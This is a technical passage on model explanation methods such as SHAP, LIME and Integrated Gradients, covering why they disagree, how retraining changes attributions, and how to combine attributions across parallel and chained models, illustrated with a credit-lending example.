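Later measurements suggest that methods can agree on which features matter but rank them differently. In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the correlation between their rankings was 0.43 and not statistically significant.

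### Methods that answer different questions

The COMPAS results suggest one possible cause of disagreement. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs consistently disagreed.

Koenen and Wright reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS and explain it mainly by differences in what the methods measure, not in their quality. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. In their simulated regression, both gave a linear feature an attribution of about 1 whatever its value, because its slope was always 1. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients are meant to divide the output among the features, relative to a baseline, which is always zero for Gradient × Input.

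Attribution methods can rank features differently and both be right. For $f = x_1^2 + 3x_2$ at (2, 2), the slopes are 4 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, so the plain gradient ranks $x_1$ first because a small change to it would move the output more. Compared with a baseline of (0, 0), $x_1$ adds 4 to the output and $x_2$ adds 6, so Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both rank $x_2$ first.

Han and colleagues generalised this idea in 2022. As Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues summarise it in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), LIME, SHAP and the common gradient methods all approximate the model locally with a simpler function, but differ in where and how they fit it. The plain gradient uses the immediate surroundings of the case, whereas KernelSHAP uses mixtures of the case and the baseline. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites the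 resulting theorem that no single method can approximate every model faithfully everywhere. In practice, this means choosing the region that matters for the question, then using a method that fits the model there.

Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for checking that two methods answer the same question before anyone reports a disagreement:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, with the same grouping.
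2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a longer run of the same method.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods match on all of these points.

A value function has only one set of Shapley values, so two Shapley methods should never disagree at the last step. If KernelSHAP and order sampling still differ after long runs, the company should look for a bug or a hidden setting.

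Methods from different families can still differ, because they divide interactions differently, as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value did for $x_1^2x_2$. The protocol doesn't check for this, although Sarpong and Commey say elsewhere that the methods should also share a path and a distribution of altered inputs. An analyst could easily add a step that runs both methods on a small function whose attributions can be worked out by hand.

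### Sampling error and correlated features

The sampling error between reruns of a method can also be a baseline for judging other changes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) used it to study how attributions change when age enters a model in discrete steps instead of as a continuous number. The study reran each method with new seeds on unchanged inputs, then compared the resulting changes in attributions with those from the new representation. The attribution of age changed by more than the sampling error in all six conditions for KernelSHAP, but in only two for LIME. Rerunning LIME also changed the ranking of features more than the new representation did.

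The credit company can use the same measure to compare two methods. If LIME's attributions differ from KernelSHAP's no more than they differ between LIME runs with different seeds, the company has no disagreement to explain and needs more samples.

Correlated features cause a different kind of disagreement. In the earlier example, the marginal and conditional value functions divided the credit differently between a feature and its unused copy. More samples won't help, because both answers are exact. The company can add up the correlated features' attributions under each method. In the example both totals are 1, so the methods disagree only about how to divide the credit between two columns with the same information.

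The totals don't always match. In the earlier example, where the model computes $A \cdot B$ and $C$ is an unused copy of $B$, the marginal attributions of $B$ and $C$ total ½, while their conditional attributions total ⅓. Grouping the features afterwards therefore doesn't remove the need to agree on the value function.

### Equally accurate models with different attributions

Correlation can also change the attributions when the method stays the same. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are copies of each other in the training data, a model that outputs $x_1$ and a model that outputs $x_2$ make identical predictions for every real applicant, but their marginal attributions at (1, 1) are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both models fit the data equally well, so which one the company gets may depend on chance.

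Boosted trees can amplify a small accident of this kind, because each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If an early tree splits on income, it removes much of the signal that income shares with the debt-to-income ratio, so later trees are less likely to use the ratio. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) derive an idealised formula in which the feature chosen first becomes $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation. This is 5.3 times for a correlation of 0.9. When they trained trees with a single split, the first feature appeared in only about twice as many splits as the other, so the formula greatly overstates the effect. In a random forest the trees don't depend on one another, and the imbalance shrinks as the forest grows.

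The paper's main theorem concerns rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values across many applicants. It considers three properties that people might want from such a ranking:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model's attributions do.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every retrained model.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in some order. (This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of efficiency.)

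Suppose one model relies more on income and an equally good model relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the one that relies more on the debt ratio. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

The proof is correct and very simple, since no single order can match two opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues also checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. But the proof doesn't show how often equally good models have opposite orders in practice.

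Correlation alone does not make the ranking of two features unstable; they must also be similar in importance. The paper's abstract describes the ranking of correlated features as a coin flip, but its results include clear exceptions. In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, three pairs of features had correlations of 0.50 to 0.86, and none was unstable. In breast cancer data, a pair with a correlation of 0.82 changed order between retrained models only 2% of the time, whereas a pair with a correlation of 0.98 and nearly equal importance did so 48% of the time.

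### How often retraining changes the reasons

Caraker and colleagues report that attributions were unstable in 68% of 77 public data sets. They consider this a lower bound, because the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at its 10% threshold. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

Some of their results may overstate the effect of retraining. In their standard set-up, each model had its own test set, so the attributions also varied because they described different people. With breast cancer data, 162 of the 435 pairs of features changed order more than 10% of the time in this set-up, compared with 102 when the researchers used one test set for every model.

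Caraker and colleagues trained 25 boosted-tree models on 10,000 simulated loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonuses, and three unrelated features. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43% had a different main reason depending on which model was used. The reason switched most often between salary and bonus. The researchers built the correlations into the data, so the percentage won't carry over to real lending. But the experiment shows that retraining a model could change the main reason for many refusals while its accuracy stays much the same.

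Retraining affects neural networks differently. Caraker and colleagues found that 87% of feature pairs were unstable in networks trained on the breast cancer data. To see how much of this came from KernelSHAP, they explained one fixed network 20 times with different random sets of 50 baseline records. Only 11% of pairs were unstable, and only 4% with sets of 200, so most of the instability came from the networks. A company that fixes its baseline, as the loan specification requires, would avoid the instability caused by varying the baseline records.

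Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separate three sources of randomness in training a neural network: the initial weights, the order in which the network sees the data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. For each source, they trained 100 networks varying only that source, and they trained another 100 varying all three. They compared the top features of pairs of networks that were about equally accurate and predicted the same class for the same case.

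On three tabular data sets, changing the initial weights generally reduced the overlap between the networks' top features the most, and changing the initial weights, data order and dropout together had a similar effect. Changing only the data order or only the dropout produced more networks of nearly equal accuracy, but their top features overlapped more. Having many nearly equally accurate models is therefore no evidence that their attributions differ widely. On images, the effects of these changes differed much less, but the researchers also used another type of network there, so they can't identify the reason.

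For boosted trees, the randomness comes from sampling the data. Caraker and colleagues found that their models were identical for all 50 seeds when training used every row and column. Instability appeared when each tree used a random sample of rows, or when each model received a different subset of the data. A company that wants to reproduce an explanation should record each of these settings separately. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable, but the choice between two equally good models is still arbitrary.

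*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that make the same predictions and traces the remaining differences in their explanations to the family of functions each was selected from in training, such as trees or linear models. A company that replaces boosted trees with logistic regression should therefore expect the reasons it gives some applicants to change even when their scores do not.

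The attribution method can hide or exaggerate these differences. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* found that LIME almost always ranked the same feature first for every model in a set, while SHAP preserved more of the variation between them. Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures the loss of accuracy, can exaggerate the differences. In the breast cancer experiment by Caraker and colleagues, 91% of feature pairs were unstable under permutation importance and 41% under TreeSHAP. Agreement between retrained models under one method is therefore weak evidence that the models work alike.

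### What each remedy describes

**Choosing one method by a test.** The company can choose the method that does best on a faithfulness test tied to the intended use, with removed features replaced by values from the agreed baseline. It should choose the test before it sees the attributions, or it may just pick the explanation it likes. Unlike any of the remedies below, this gives a result that both describes the deployed model and answers one stated question.

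**Averaging LIME with SHAP.** For the product $x_1x_2$, the simplified LIME gave 4.67 and 2.67, and the Shapley values were 4 and 2. Their averages are 4.33 and 2.33, which sum to 6.67. This matches neither the rise in the model's output, which is 6, nor the rise in LIME's fitted line, which is 7.33. Default tabular LIME has no baseline applicant, so its average with SHAP is even harder to interpret. Averaging may reduce noise when two methods estimate the same quantity, but otherwise it only hides the difference between them.

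**Training for agreement.** Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model instead of the explanation. They train a neural network to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{prediction loss} + \lambda\times\text{disagreement between two attribution methods}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on agreement. The two methods are the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and the researchers measure disagreement through the correlations between their attributions and between their rankings.

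On California house prices, pairwise rank agreement between these two methods rose from 87% to 96%. It also rose from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and on all three data sets the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

The attributions now describe the retrained model, so they can't explain the old model's decisions. Schwarzschild and colleagues expected the training to make the network behave more linearly near each case, because the slope along the whole path from the baseline would then match the slope at the end. Simpler behaviour may be useful in itself, but they acknowledge that agreement between methods doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable.

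Methods can disagree even on a perfectly linear model. The plain gradient gives each feature's coefficient alone, while Integrated Gradients multiplies the coefficient by the feature's distance from the baseline, so the two can rank the features differently.

**Averaging across retrained models.** Caraker and colleagues recommend a method they call DASH, which involves training perhaps 25 models with different seeds and averaging the sizes of their SHAP values. It does not change the deployed model. In simulations with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, the order of correlated features changed 16–19% of the time with one model and 3–4% of the time with averages of 25.

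Some pairs need many more models. If the average gap in importance between two features is $\Delta$ and the gap varies between models with standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of models needed to keep the order from reversing more than 5% of the time is about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

For the most unstable breast cancer pair, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so the company would need about 120 models. But Caraker and colleagues report that this pair changed order 30% of the time in averages of 25 models and never in averages of 50. This is probably because they had trained only 50 models, so there was only one possible average of 50.

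Reporting a tie between two features often makes more sense than ranking them. Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models and dividing the average gap between the features by its standard error. If the result is between −1.96 and 1.96, the data don't support putting either feature first. Apicella and colleagues advise publishing any average with a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation or how often each feature reaches the top $k$. An average of 0.5 could mean that every model gives the feature 0.5, or that half the models give it 1 and the rest give it 0.

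The averaged attributions describe what this training procedure tends to produce from these data. If half of the retrained models output $x_1$ and half output $x_2$, the averages are ½ and ½, even though the deployed model may ignore $x_2$. The averages are useful to a company deciding which features to collect, or to a researcher who wants to know what the data can support.

The averaged ranking is less useful for explaining a refusal. Caraker and colleagues recommend using it to choose the reasons that American lenders must give refused applicants, and in their simulated loans it made every applicant's main reason stable. But the applicant needs to know why the deployed model refused her, and a reason can be stable across averages without being the main reason in that model. The lender can explain the deployed model and use the retrained ones to decide how precise to be. If salary and bonus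 keep swapping ranks across the retrained models, it could combine them into a single reason, "income", whose total attribution Caraker and colleagues expect to remain stable.

The bank also needs attributions for the deployed credit model if it wants to combine them with those from the fraud company. Averages of absolute attributions have no signs, so they don't sum to the change in the credit score. Averages of signed attributions exactly describe a system that deploys all the retrained models together and uses the mean of their outputs.

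## Models side by side: explaining the whole or adding up the parts

A company that deploys several retrained models and averages their outputs is running them in parallel. Each model scores the same applicant, and a formula combines the scores. One way to explain the result, called *wrapping*, is to treat the whole system as a single function and explain that. The other is to explain each model separately and combine the attributions. Wrapping directly produces the explanation the specification calls for, so any shortcut has to give the same result.

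### Wrapping the system

An analyst can wrap a system in a function that takes the original features, runs every component and returns the final output. Any model-agnostic method can then explain this function as if it were a single model. When the method mixes an applicant's features with those of a baseline applicant, every component scores the same mixture.

The analyst has to be able to run every component. Chen and colleagues consider this impractical when the models are proprietary and belong to different institutions. The bank would need only scores for invented applicants, not the code. But explaining one rejection can take millions of runs, and a company that sells scores may well refuse to answer that many queries.

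Wrapping can also be slow. In *mSHAP*, Matthews and Hartman (2021) consider two car-insurance models, one for the number of claims and one for the cost per claim. An insurer multiplies their outputs to get the expected cost of a policy. With 45 features and only 100 baseline records, KernelSHAP took 2.27 seconds per policy on a laptop, which would come to about 131 days for the five million policies in their test data. They estimate that explaining each model with TreeSHAP and combining the results would take under three hours. The difference matters to an insurer that audits its whole portfolio, but explaining a few refusals a day takes only seconds even with KernelSHAP.

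Even with unlimited computing time, wrapping doesn't show which component carried an effect. For the refused applicant in the loan example, it would give the short credit history −0.09 without showing that −0.04 came through the credit score and −0.05 through the fraud score. Chen and colleagues examined the components of a system in which a boosted-tree model combined the predictions of five neural networks. They found that the boosted-tree model lowered its output when one network's prediction was high. An analyst who saw only the wrapped attributions would have missed this.

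### When adding the parts gives the same answer

Suppose the system's output is a weighted sum of its components, $F(x) = \sum_k w_k f_k(x)$, with fixed weights. Under the marginal value function,

$$v_F(S) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_k w_k f_k(x_S, X_{\bar S})\Bigr] = \sum_k w_k\, v_k(S)$$

When feature $i$ joins the known features, the change in $v_F$ is therefore the weighted sum of the changes in the $v_k$. The Shapley formula averages these changes over the same orders for every component, so

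$$\phi_i(F) = \sum_k w_k\, \phi_i(f_k)$$

The proof requires the weights to be the same for every mixture of applicant and baseline, because otherwise we can't move them outside the expectation. The attributions must explain the same quantity that the formula adds up. All the components must explain the same case and use the same baseline and value function.

They also need the same list of features. This is easy with marginal attributions, because a column that a model doesn't use gets zero and doesn't change the attributions of the other columns. With conditional attributions, each company would have to explain its model using every other company's columns as well as its own.

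A check of the total can miss a mismatched baseline. Suppose a system averages two companies' models, $x_1x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, and the explained case is (2, 3). One company uses a baseline of (0, 1) and the other uses (0, 0).

| Function explained | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, baseline (0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Sum, baseline (0, 0) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Average of the two rows above | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
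| Whole system, baseline (0, 0) | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Whole system, baseline (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The mismatched average has the correct total for a baseline of (0, 0), but it ranks $x_1$ first when $x_2$ should be first.

Many common ensembles meet the conditions. Chen and colleagues note that bagged ensembles, such as random forests, give each of $k$ models a weight of $1/k$, while boosted ensembles give each a weight of 1. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) uses the same weighted sum to describe tree ensembles and includes majority voting as the case of equal weights. With majority voting, linearity applies to the share of trees that vote for a class but not to which class wins, because that depends on a cutoff.

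If the companies estimate their attributions by sampling feature orders, they should agree on the orders as well as the baseline. The estimate from a fixed set of orders is linear in the model, so the combined figures will exactly equal the wrapped estimate from those orders, including its sampling error. If each company samples its own orders, the two agree only on average.

The weights must also be the ones the system uses. The R package *shapley* averages SHAP values across models and weights each model by its performance, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. Suppose an ensemble gives one model a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, while their performance scores are 0.8 and 0.7. If income has an attribution of 0.2 in the first model and 0 in the second, its attribution in the ensemble is 0.18. Weighting by performance would give 0.11 instead. Such an average may help select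 features for future models, which is the package's stated purpose, but it doesn't explain the ensemble's output.

### Averages on different scales

Suppose one model has log-odds of $4x_1$ and another has log-odds of $x_2$. The system converts both to probabilities and averages them. At (1, 1) the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.731, and at the baseline of (0, 0) both are 0.5. Each feature affects only one model, so the attribution for $x_1$ is half of 0.482 and the attribution for $x_2$ is half of 0.231.

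| Quantity explained | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability, the system's output | 0.241 | 0.116 | 0.357 |
| Log-odds of the average probability | 1.18 | 0.60 | 1.79 |
| Average of the two models' log-odds | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Averaging the log-odds attributions gives the last row, in which $x_1$ is four times as important as $x_2$. For the system's actual output, $x_1$ is about twice as important. The last row correctly explains a different system, which averages the log-odds before converting them to a probability and would output 0.92 here instead of 0.86. Computing the middle row requires wrapping, because the log-odds of an average probability differ from the average of the log-odds.

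This mistake is easy to make with standard software. On GitHub, asstergi (2018), in *Output value in binary classification task is outside [0, 1] range*, asked why SHAP reported impossible probabilities for a classifier built with XGBoost, a program for training boosted trees. The answer was that the values were log-odds. If an analyst compared a log-odds attribution of 4 from the first model above with a probability attribution of 0.231 from the second, $x_1$ would look about 17 times as important as $x_2$.

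CaTabRa's *Explanations*, the documentation for a tool that builds models for tabular data, cites this problem as the reason the tool doesn't combine explanations automatically. The tool explains each ensemble member separately, and users are advised to compare the results qualitatively. This is a sensible default, but if the ensemble averages probabilities, an analyst can do better by computing every explanation on the probability scale. Seldon's *shap wrappers* lists raw output, probability and log loss among the scales available for tree models.

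The choice of scale can also change how features rank within a single model. Chen and colleagues found that the order of a model's most important features changed when they explained its probabilities instead of its log-odds.

### Effects that cancel

Suppose a system outputs $A - B$, and both components output $x_1$. If $x_1$ is 1 in the explained case and 0 in the baseline, its attribution is 1 in each component. The system always outputs 0, so the correct attribution for the system is 0, which is the result of subtracting one component's attribution from the other's. If the analyst instead adds the absolute values of the two attributions, the total is 2, and a feature with no effect on the output appears important.

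The zero is correct, but it doesn't show that the contributions of $x_1$ through $A$ and $B$ cancel. If the company replaces $B$ with a version that outputs $0.5x_1$, the attribution of $x_1$ in the system rises to 0.5, even though $A$ hasn't changed. An engineer who maintains the system therefore needs to know about the +1 and the −1, while someone explaining a decision to an applicant needs the 0.

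Absolute totals measure how much a component's features move its output in either direction, not how much the component contributes or how far it can be trusted. *SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (2026) tried giving more weight to the specialised models in a system that had larger absolute attributions. In the experiments, attributions were not automatically a reliable guide to weighting, and the result depended strongly on how the method reduced each model's attributions to a single number.

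### Weights that depend on the input

In a *mixture of experts*, a component called the *gate* sets the weights of the other models, the *experts*, separately for each input. Because the weights then depend on the features, the proof no longer applies.

Suppose a lender has one expert for applicants with a short credit history and another for those with a long one. The gate gives all the weight to the matching expert. Both experts use only missed payments as input.

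| Expert | Output with a missed payment | Output without one |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Long history | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The applicant being explained has a missed payment and a short history, so the model's output for her is 0.3. The baseline applicant has neither, and the output for him is 0.7. An analyst who weights the experts' attributions by the gate's weights for the first applicant uses only the short-history expert. That expert attributes −0.2 to the missed payment and 0 to the short history, which accounts for only half of the −0.4 difference between the outputs.

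Wrapping gives −0.15 for the missed payment and −0.25 for the short history. The most important feature was missing from the other explanation because it acts only through the gate. With $g_k$ for the gate's weights and $x'$ for the baseline, the difference in output splits into two parts:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \sum_k g_k(x)\bigl[f_k(x) - f_k(x')\bigr] + \sum_k \bigl[g_k(x) - g_k(x')\bigr] f_k(x')$$

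The gate-weighted attributions add up to the first part. The second part is the effect of switching experts while keeping their baseline outputs. Here it is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, which is the missing amount.

However, the attributions can be wrong even when their total is correct. If the short-history expert also gave 0.7 to applicants without a missed payment, the second part would be zero. The gate-weighted attributions would then be −0.4 and 0, which add up to the correct total of −0.4, but the correct attributions would be −0.25 and −0.15.

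Recent work often uses gate-weighted attributions anyway. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Explanations for Mixture of Experts Graph Models in Malware Detection*, describe a detector with six experts that examine a program's control flow graph, a map of the paths its execution can take. They explain each expert in terms of the graph's connections and combine the explanations using the gate's weights. This shows which connections the selected experts relied on, but not why the gate selected those experts. *ConceptM3oE* (2026), which applies a mixture of experts to pathology, reports attributions both for each expert and after gate weighting. Reporting both lets a reader see how the experts differ, though neither explains the gate.

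Omitting the gate matters more when it determines more of the system's output. *CoCoAFusE* (2025) describes mixtures of experts as a way to move complexity from the experts to the gate, with each expert handling a simpler part of the problem. In an extreme case, every expert outputs a constant and only the gate responds to the input. The experts' attributions would then all be zero, however much the system's output varied.

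If wrapping is too slow, the analyst can explain the gate as well. Each term $g_k f_k$ is a product of two outputs, like the insurance models that Matthews and Hartman study. For a single baseline, their formula for a product $ab$ simplifies to

$$\phi_i(ab) = \phi_i(a)\,\frac{b(x) + b(x')}{2} + \phi_i(b)\,\frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}$$

For a product of two models, the rule multiplies each model's attributions by the average of the other model's outputs at the explained case and the baseline. For $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 1), this gives the correct Shapley values, 2 × 2 = 4 for $x_1$ and 2 × 1 = 2 for $x_2$. In the lending example, applying the rule to both experts and their gate weights gives −0.15 and −0.25, again the same values as wrapping.

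The formula is exact here because features don't interact inside the gate or the experts. It isn't exact in general, because an attribution doesn't show whether an effect came from one feature alone or from several together, and the two cases can affect a product differently. Matthews and Hartman also compare with an average over many records, which leaves a remainder because the average of a product isn't the product of the averages. They divide this remainder among the features in proportion to the size of each feature's attribution. Applying the formula to one baseline applicant at a time and averaging the results would avoid the remainder.

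In their simulations with three features, the combined attributions had the same sign as KernelSHAP's about 85% of the time and the same rank about 63% of the time. With 10 to 50 features, the figures fell to 74% and 25%. Some of this disagreement may come from KernelSHAP's sampling error, and matching ranks exactly is harder with more features. Even so, the signs differed about a quarter of the time, which is a good reason to wrap the system whenever a single decision matters.

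### Opposite signs for one feature

Two components may give the same feature attributions with opposite signs. Before reporting a conflict, the analyst should rule out several simpler causes.

The models' outputs may point in opposite directions. A high credit score is good and a high fraud score is bad, so a feature that lowers the credit score and raises the fraud score hurts the applicant twice. Multiplying each attribution by the component's weight in the system makes the directions agree and puts credit points and fraud points into the same units.

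The baselines may differ. If a model's output rises steadily with income, an applicant who earns \$50,000 gets a positive attribution for income against a baseline of \$40,000 and a negative one against a baseline of \$60,000, even though the model is the same.

The value functions may also differ. Suppose a model computes $2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data and both have a mean of 0. At (1, 1), the marginal attribution of $x_2$ is −1, but its conditional attribution is +½, because $x_1$ is high whenever $x_2$ is high.

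If the signs still differ after these corrections, and sampling error can't explain the difference, the conflict is real. For example, one repayment model might lower its estimate by 0.10 because an applicant recently changed jobs, while another raises its estimate by 0.08. If the system averages the models, the net attribution is −0.01. This correctly explains the system's output, but the analyst should report both models' attributions to whoever maintains the models, because they may have been trained on different populations or one of them may have a fault.

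### Systems with several outputs

Some systems return several outputs side by side, such as a probability of repayment and an expected loss. In *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove that a method satisfying the classical Shapley requirements (efficiency, linearity and the two fairness requirements) for a list of outputs must compute each output's attributions separately, using only that output. Such a method therefore cannot give each feature a single attribution for all the outputs, although that would be convenient.

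To see why, suppose the repayment probability rises by 1 once all the features in some group are known, and the expected loss never changes. Features outside the group have no effect, so they get zero for both outputs. Features inside the group have identical effects, so they must get identical pairs of attributions. The pairs must sum to 1 for repayment and 0 for loss, so each feature in the group gets an equal share of the 1 and zero for loss. Any set of value functions is a weighted sum of simple cases like this, so linearity extends the result to all of them.

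Biccari and colleagues note that joint explanations remain possible if a method gives up one of the requirements. An analyst can also turn the outputs into one number before explaining them. For example, if a bank values its decision as the repayment probability minus 0.1 times the expected loss in thousands of dollars, it can combine the two sets of attributions with the same weights. The bank has to choose and justify those weights, because the theorem doesn't determine them.

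Adding up a feature's attributions across all outputs can fail completely. Class probabilities always sum to 1, so by linearity each feature's attributions sum to 0 across the classes. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers* describes an "aggregated" ranking that sums SHAP values over all outputs and then takes their average magnitude. If the software follows that order, every feature scores zero for a classifier that returns probabilities. If it takes magnitudes before summing, it counts a shift from one class to another twice. To interpret the ranking, users need to check which order the software uses.

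Biccari and colleagues also trained one neural network to predict a person's age, metabolic risk and sex from blood and clinical measurements, and compared it with three networks that each predict one of these. They explained each output separately in both setups, and the two feature rankings for each output had a correlation between 0.86 and 0.95. The joint network trained in 89 seconds, compared with 249 for the separate networks, but was somewhat less accurate for age. The experiment suggests that a company could replace several parallel models with one without greatly changing which features matter, though it doesn't test the theorem.

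An earlier method seems to contradict the theorem. In *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024) give each feature one joint attribution for a whole set of class probabilities. They say that linearity, symmetry and efficiency determine this attribution uniquely, but uniqueness also requires that a feature with no effect gets zero. Without that requirement, dividing the change equally among all the features would also satisfy the three properties.

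The two results are compatible because they define addition differently. Noé and colleagues "add" two sets of probabilities by multiplying them class by class and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This is the same as adding the logarithms of the ratios between probabilities, and on that scale their method computes a separate Shapley value for each coordinate, as the theorem requires. An analyst can therefore combine these joint attributions for a system that multiplies and rescales its models' probabilities, but not for one that averages them.

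## Models in series: passing attributions back to the original features

When models run in series, an explanation of the last one attributes its output only to its direct inputs, such as a credit score produced by an earlier component. *Propagation* explains each earlier component separately and passes the attributions back until they reach the original features.

### The generalised rescale rule

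Chen and colleagues propose a rule for propagation and call the resulting method G-DeepSHAP. It extends DeepLIFT's rescale rule, which works inside one neural network, to a series that mixes linear models, trees and neural networks. For one applicant and one baseline applicant, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Attribute the last model's output to its inputs, including the component outputs it receives.
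2. Divide the attribution of each component output by the amount that component output changed from the baseline.
3. Multiply the result by the component's own attributions. If a feature feeds several components, add up its shares.
4. If the series is longer, repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier model.

In the invented loan example, the bank attributes −0.20 to the credit score, which is 100 points below the baseline applicant's, so each point of the shortfall contributes −0.002. The credit company attributes −80 points to the missed payment and −20 to the short history, which become −0.16 and −0.04. The short history also accounts for the whole −0.05 that comes through the fraud score. The correct attributions for the system are therefore −0.16 for the missed payment and −0.09 for the short history.

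For a last model $h$ that receives component outputs $g_j$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\psi_i = \sum_j \phi_i(g_j)\,\frac{\phi_j(h)}{g_j(x) - g_j(x')}$$

where $x$ is the explained case and $x'$ the baseline. Features that the last model uses directly keep their attributions from step 1.

The rule preserves the total because of efficiency. The attributions $\phi_i(g_j)$ of one component sum to $g_j(x) - g_j(x')$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $\phi_j(h)$. The $\phi_j(h)$ then sum to the change in the final output. Any method that satisfies efficiency can therefore supply the attributions for a component, but LIME and leave-one-out can't because they don't satisfy it.

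If a component's output is the same for the applicant and the baseline, the ratio is set to 0 by convention, as it is inside a single network. The total is preserved only if the last model's explanation also gives zero attribution to an input that hasn't changed, as Shapley values with a single baseline do.

With several baseline applicants, the analyst repeats the whole calculation for each one and averages at the end, because averaging sooner can lose part of the total. Suppose the last model outputs $\max(s, 0)$, where $s$ is a score. The applicant's score is 0, and two baseline applicants have scores of −1 and 1. The applicant's output is 0 and the baseline outputs are 0 and 1, so the average attribution to the score is −0.5. But the average change in the score is 0, so an analyst who divided the average attribution by the average change would be dividing by zero and could not pass the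 −0.5 back to the original features.

Chen and colleagues prove that the rule gives exact Shapley values when every model is linear. With two stages, only the last model has to be linear, provided the earlier attributions are exact. Each ratio is then the last model's coefficient, and the rule reduces to the weighted sum for models in parallel. In all other cases the rule is an approximation. The researchers acknowledge that it is biased and accept this in return for speed.

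### What happens between the baseline and the explained case

Suppose a score is $s = x_1 + x_2$ and the bank approves anyone with $s$ of at least 3. The explained case is (1, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0). Neither feature is enough for approval without the other, so the exact Shapley values are ½ and ½. The rule divides the change in approval, which is 1, by the change in score, which is 3, so each point of the score receives ⅓. The features contributed 1 and 2 points, so they receive ⅓ and ⅔. Both pairs have the correct total of 1.

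The rule uses the last model's output only at the endpoints, $s = 0$ and $s = 3$, and in effect draws a straight line between them. Moving the cutoff can change the exact attributions but not the ones the rule gives.

| Last model | Exact ($x_1$, $x_2$) | Rule ($x_1$, $x_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if $s \ge 1$, otherwise 0 | ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅔ |
| 1 if $s \ge 2$, otherwise 0 | 0, 1 | ⅓, ⅔ |
| 1 if $s \ge 3$, otherwise 0 | ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅔ |
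| Probability with log-odds $s$ | 0.151, 0.301 | 0.151, 0.302 |

In the bottom row, the last model converts the score to a probability, and the rule is almost exact because the curve bends only slightly between the two ends. The rule's errors should be small for a last model like this and large for a sharp cutoff.

No other formula could fix this using the same information. For example, the scores from the credit models $x_1x_2$ and $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ both rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 1) to 6 at (2, 3), with attributions of 4 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. In this example, approval requires a score of at least 4. In the additive model, $x_1$ alone brings the score to 4, so the exact attributions for the approval are 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. In the product model, neither feature alone gets the score above 2, so each gets ½. A bank that receives only the score and its attributions can't tell the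 two models apart, and the rule gives ⅔ and ⅓ for both, which is wrong in each case.

Opposite effects cause a different error. If the last model outputs $\max(s, 0)$ and the explained case is (1, −1), the score is 0, the same as at the baseline. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output to 1, and adding $x_2$ then lowers it back to 0. In the other order, the output stays at 0 throughout. Averaging over the two orders gives the exact attributions, +½ and −½. The rule gives 0 and 0 because there is no change in the score to pass back.

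The rule is also unstable near such a point. If $x_2$ is −0.99 instead of −1, the score and the output are both 0.01, the ratio is 1, and the rule's attributions jump to 1 and −0.99. The exact attributions change only slightly, to 0.505 and −0.495. An analyst should distrust propagated attributions whenever a component's output is close to its baseline but the component's own attributions are large.

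DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, that handles cancellation better. Chen and colleagues say it groups the features by whether their contributions are positive or negative, computes exact Shapley values for the two groups, and divides each group's value among its features in proportion to their contributions. On the $\max(s, 0)$ example this gives the correct +½ and −½. It doesn't help with the cutoff, where both contributions are positive and so belong to the same group. More groups would give more accurate results, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

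### One feature feeding two components

In the loan example, the short credit history affects both the credit score and the fraud score. This is harmless when all effects are additive, but it can cause errors when the last model is nonlinear.

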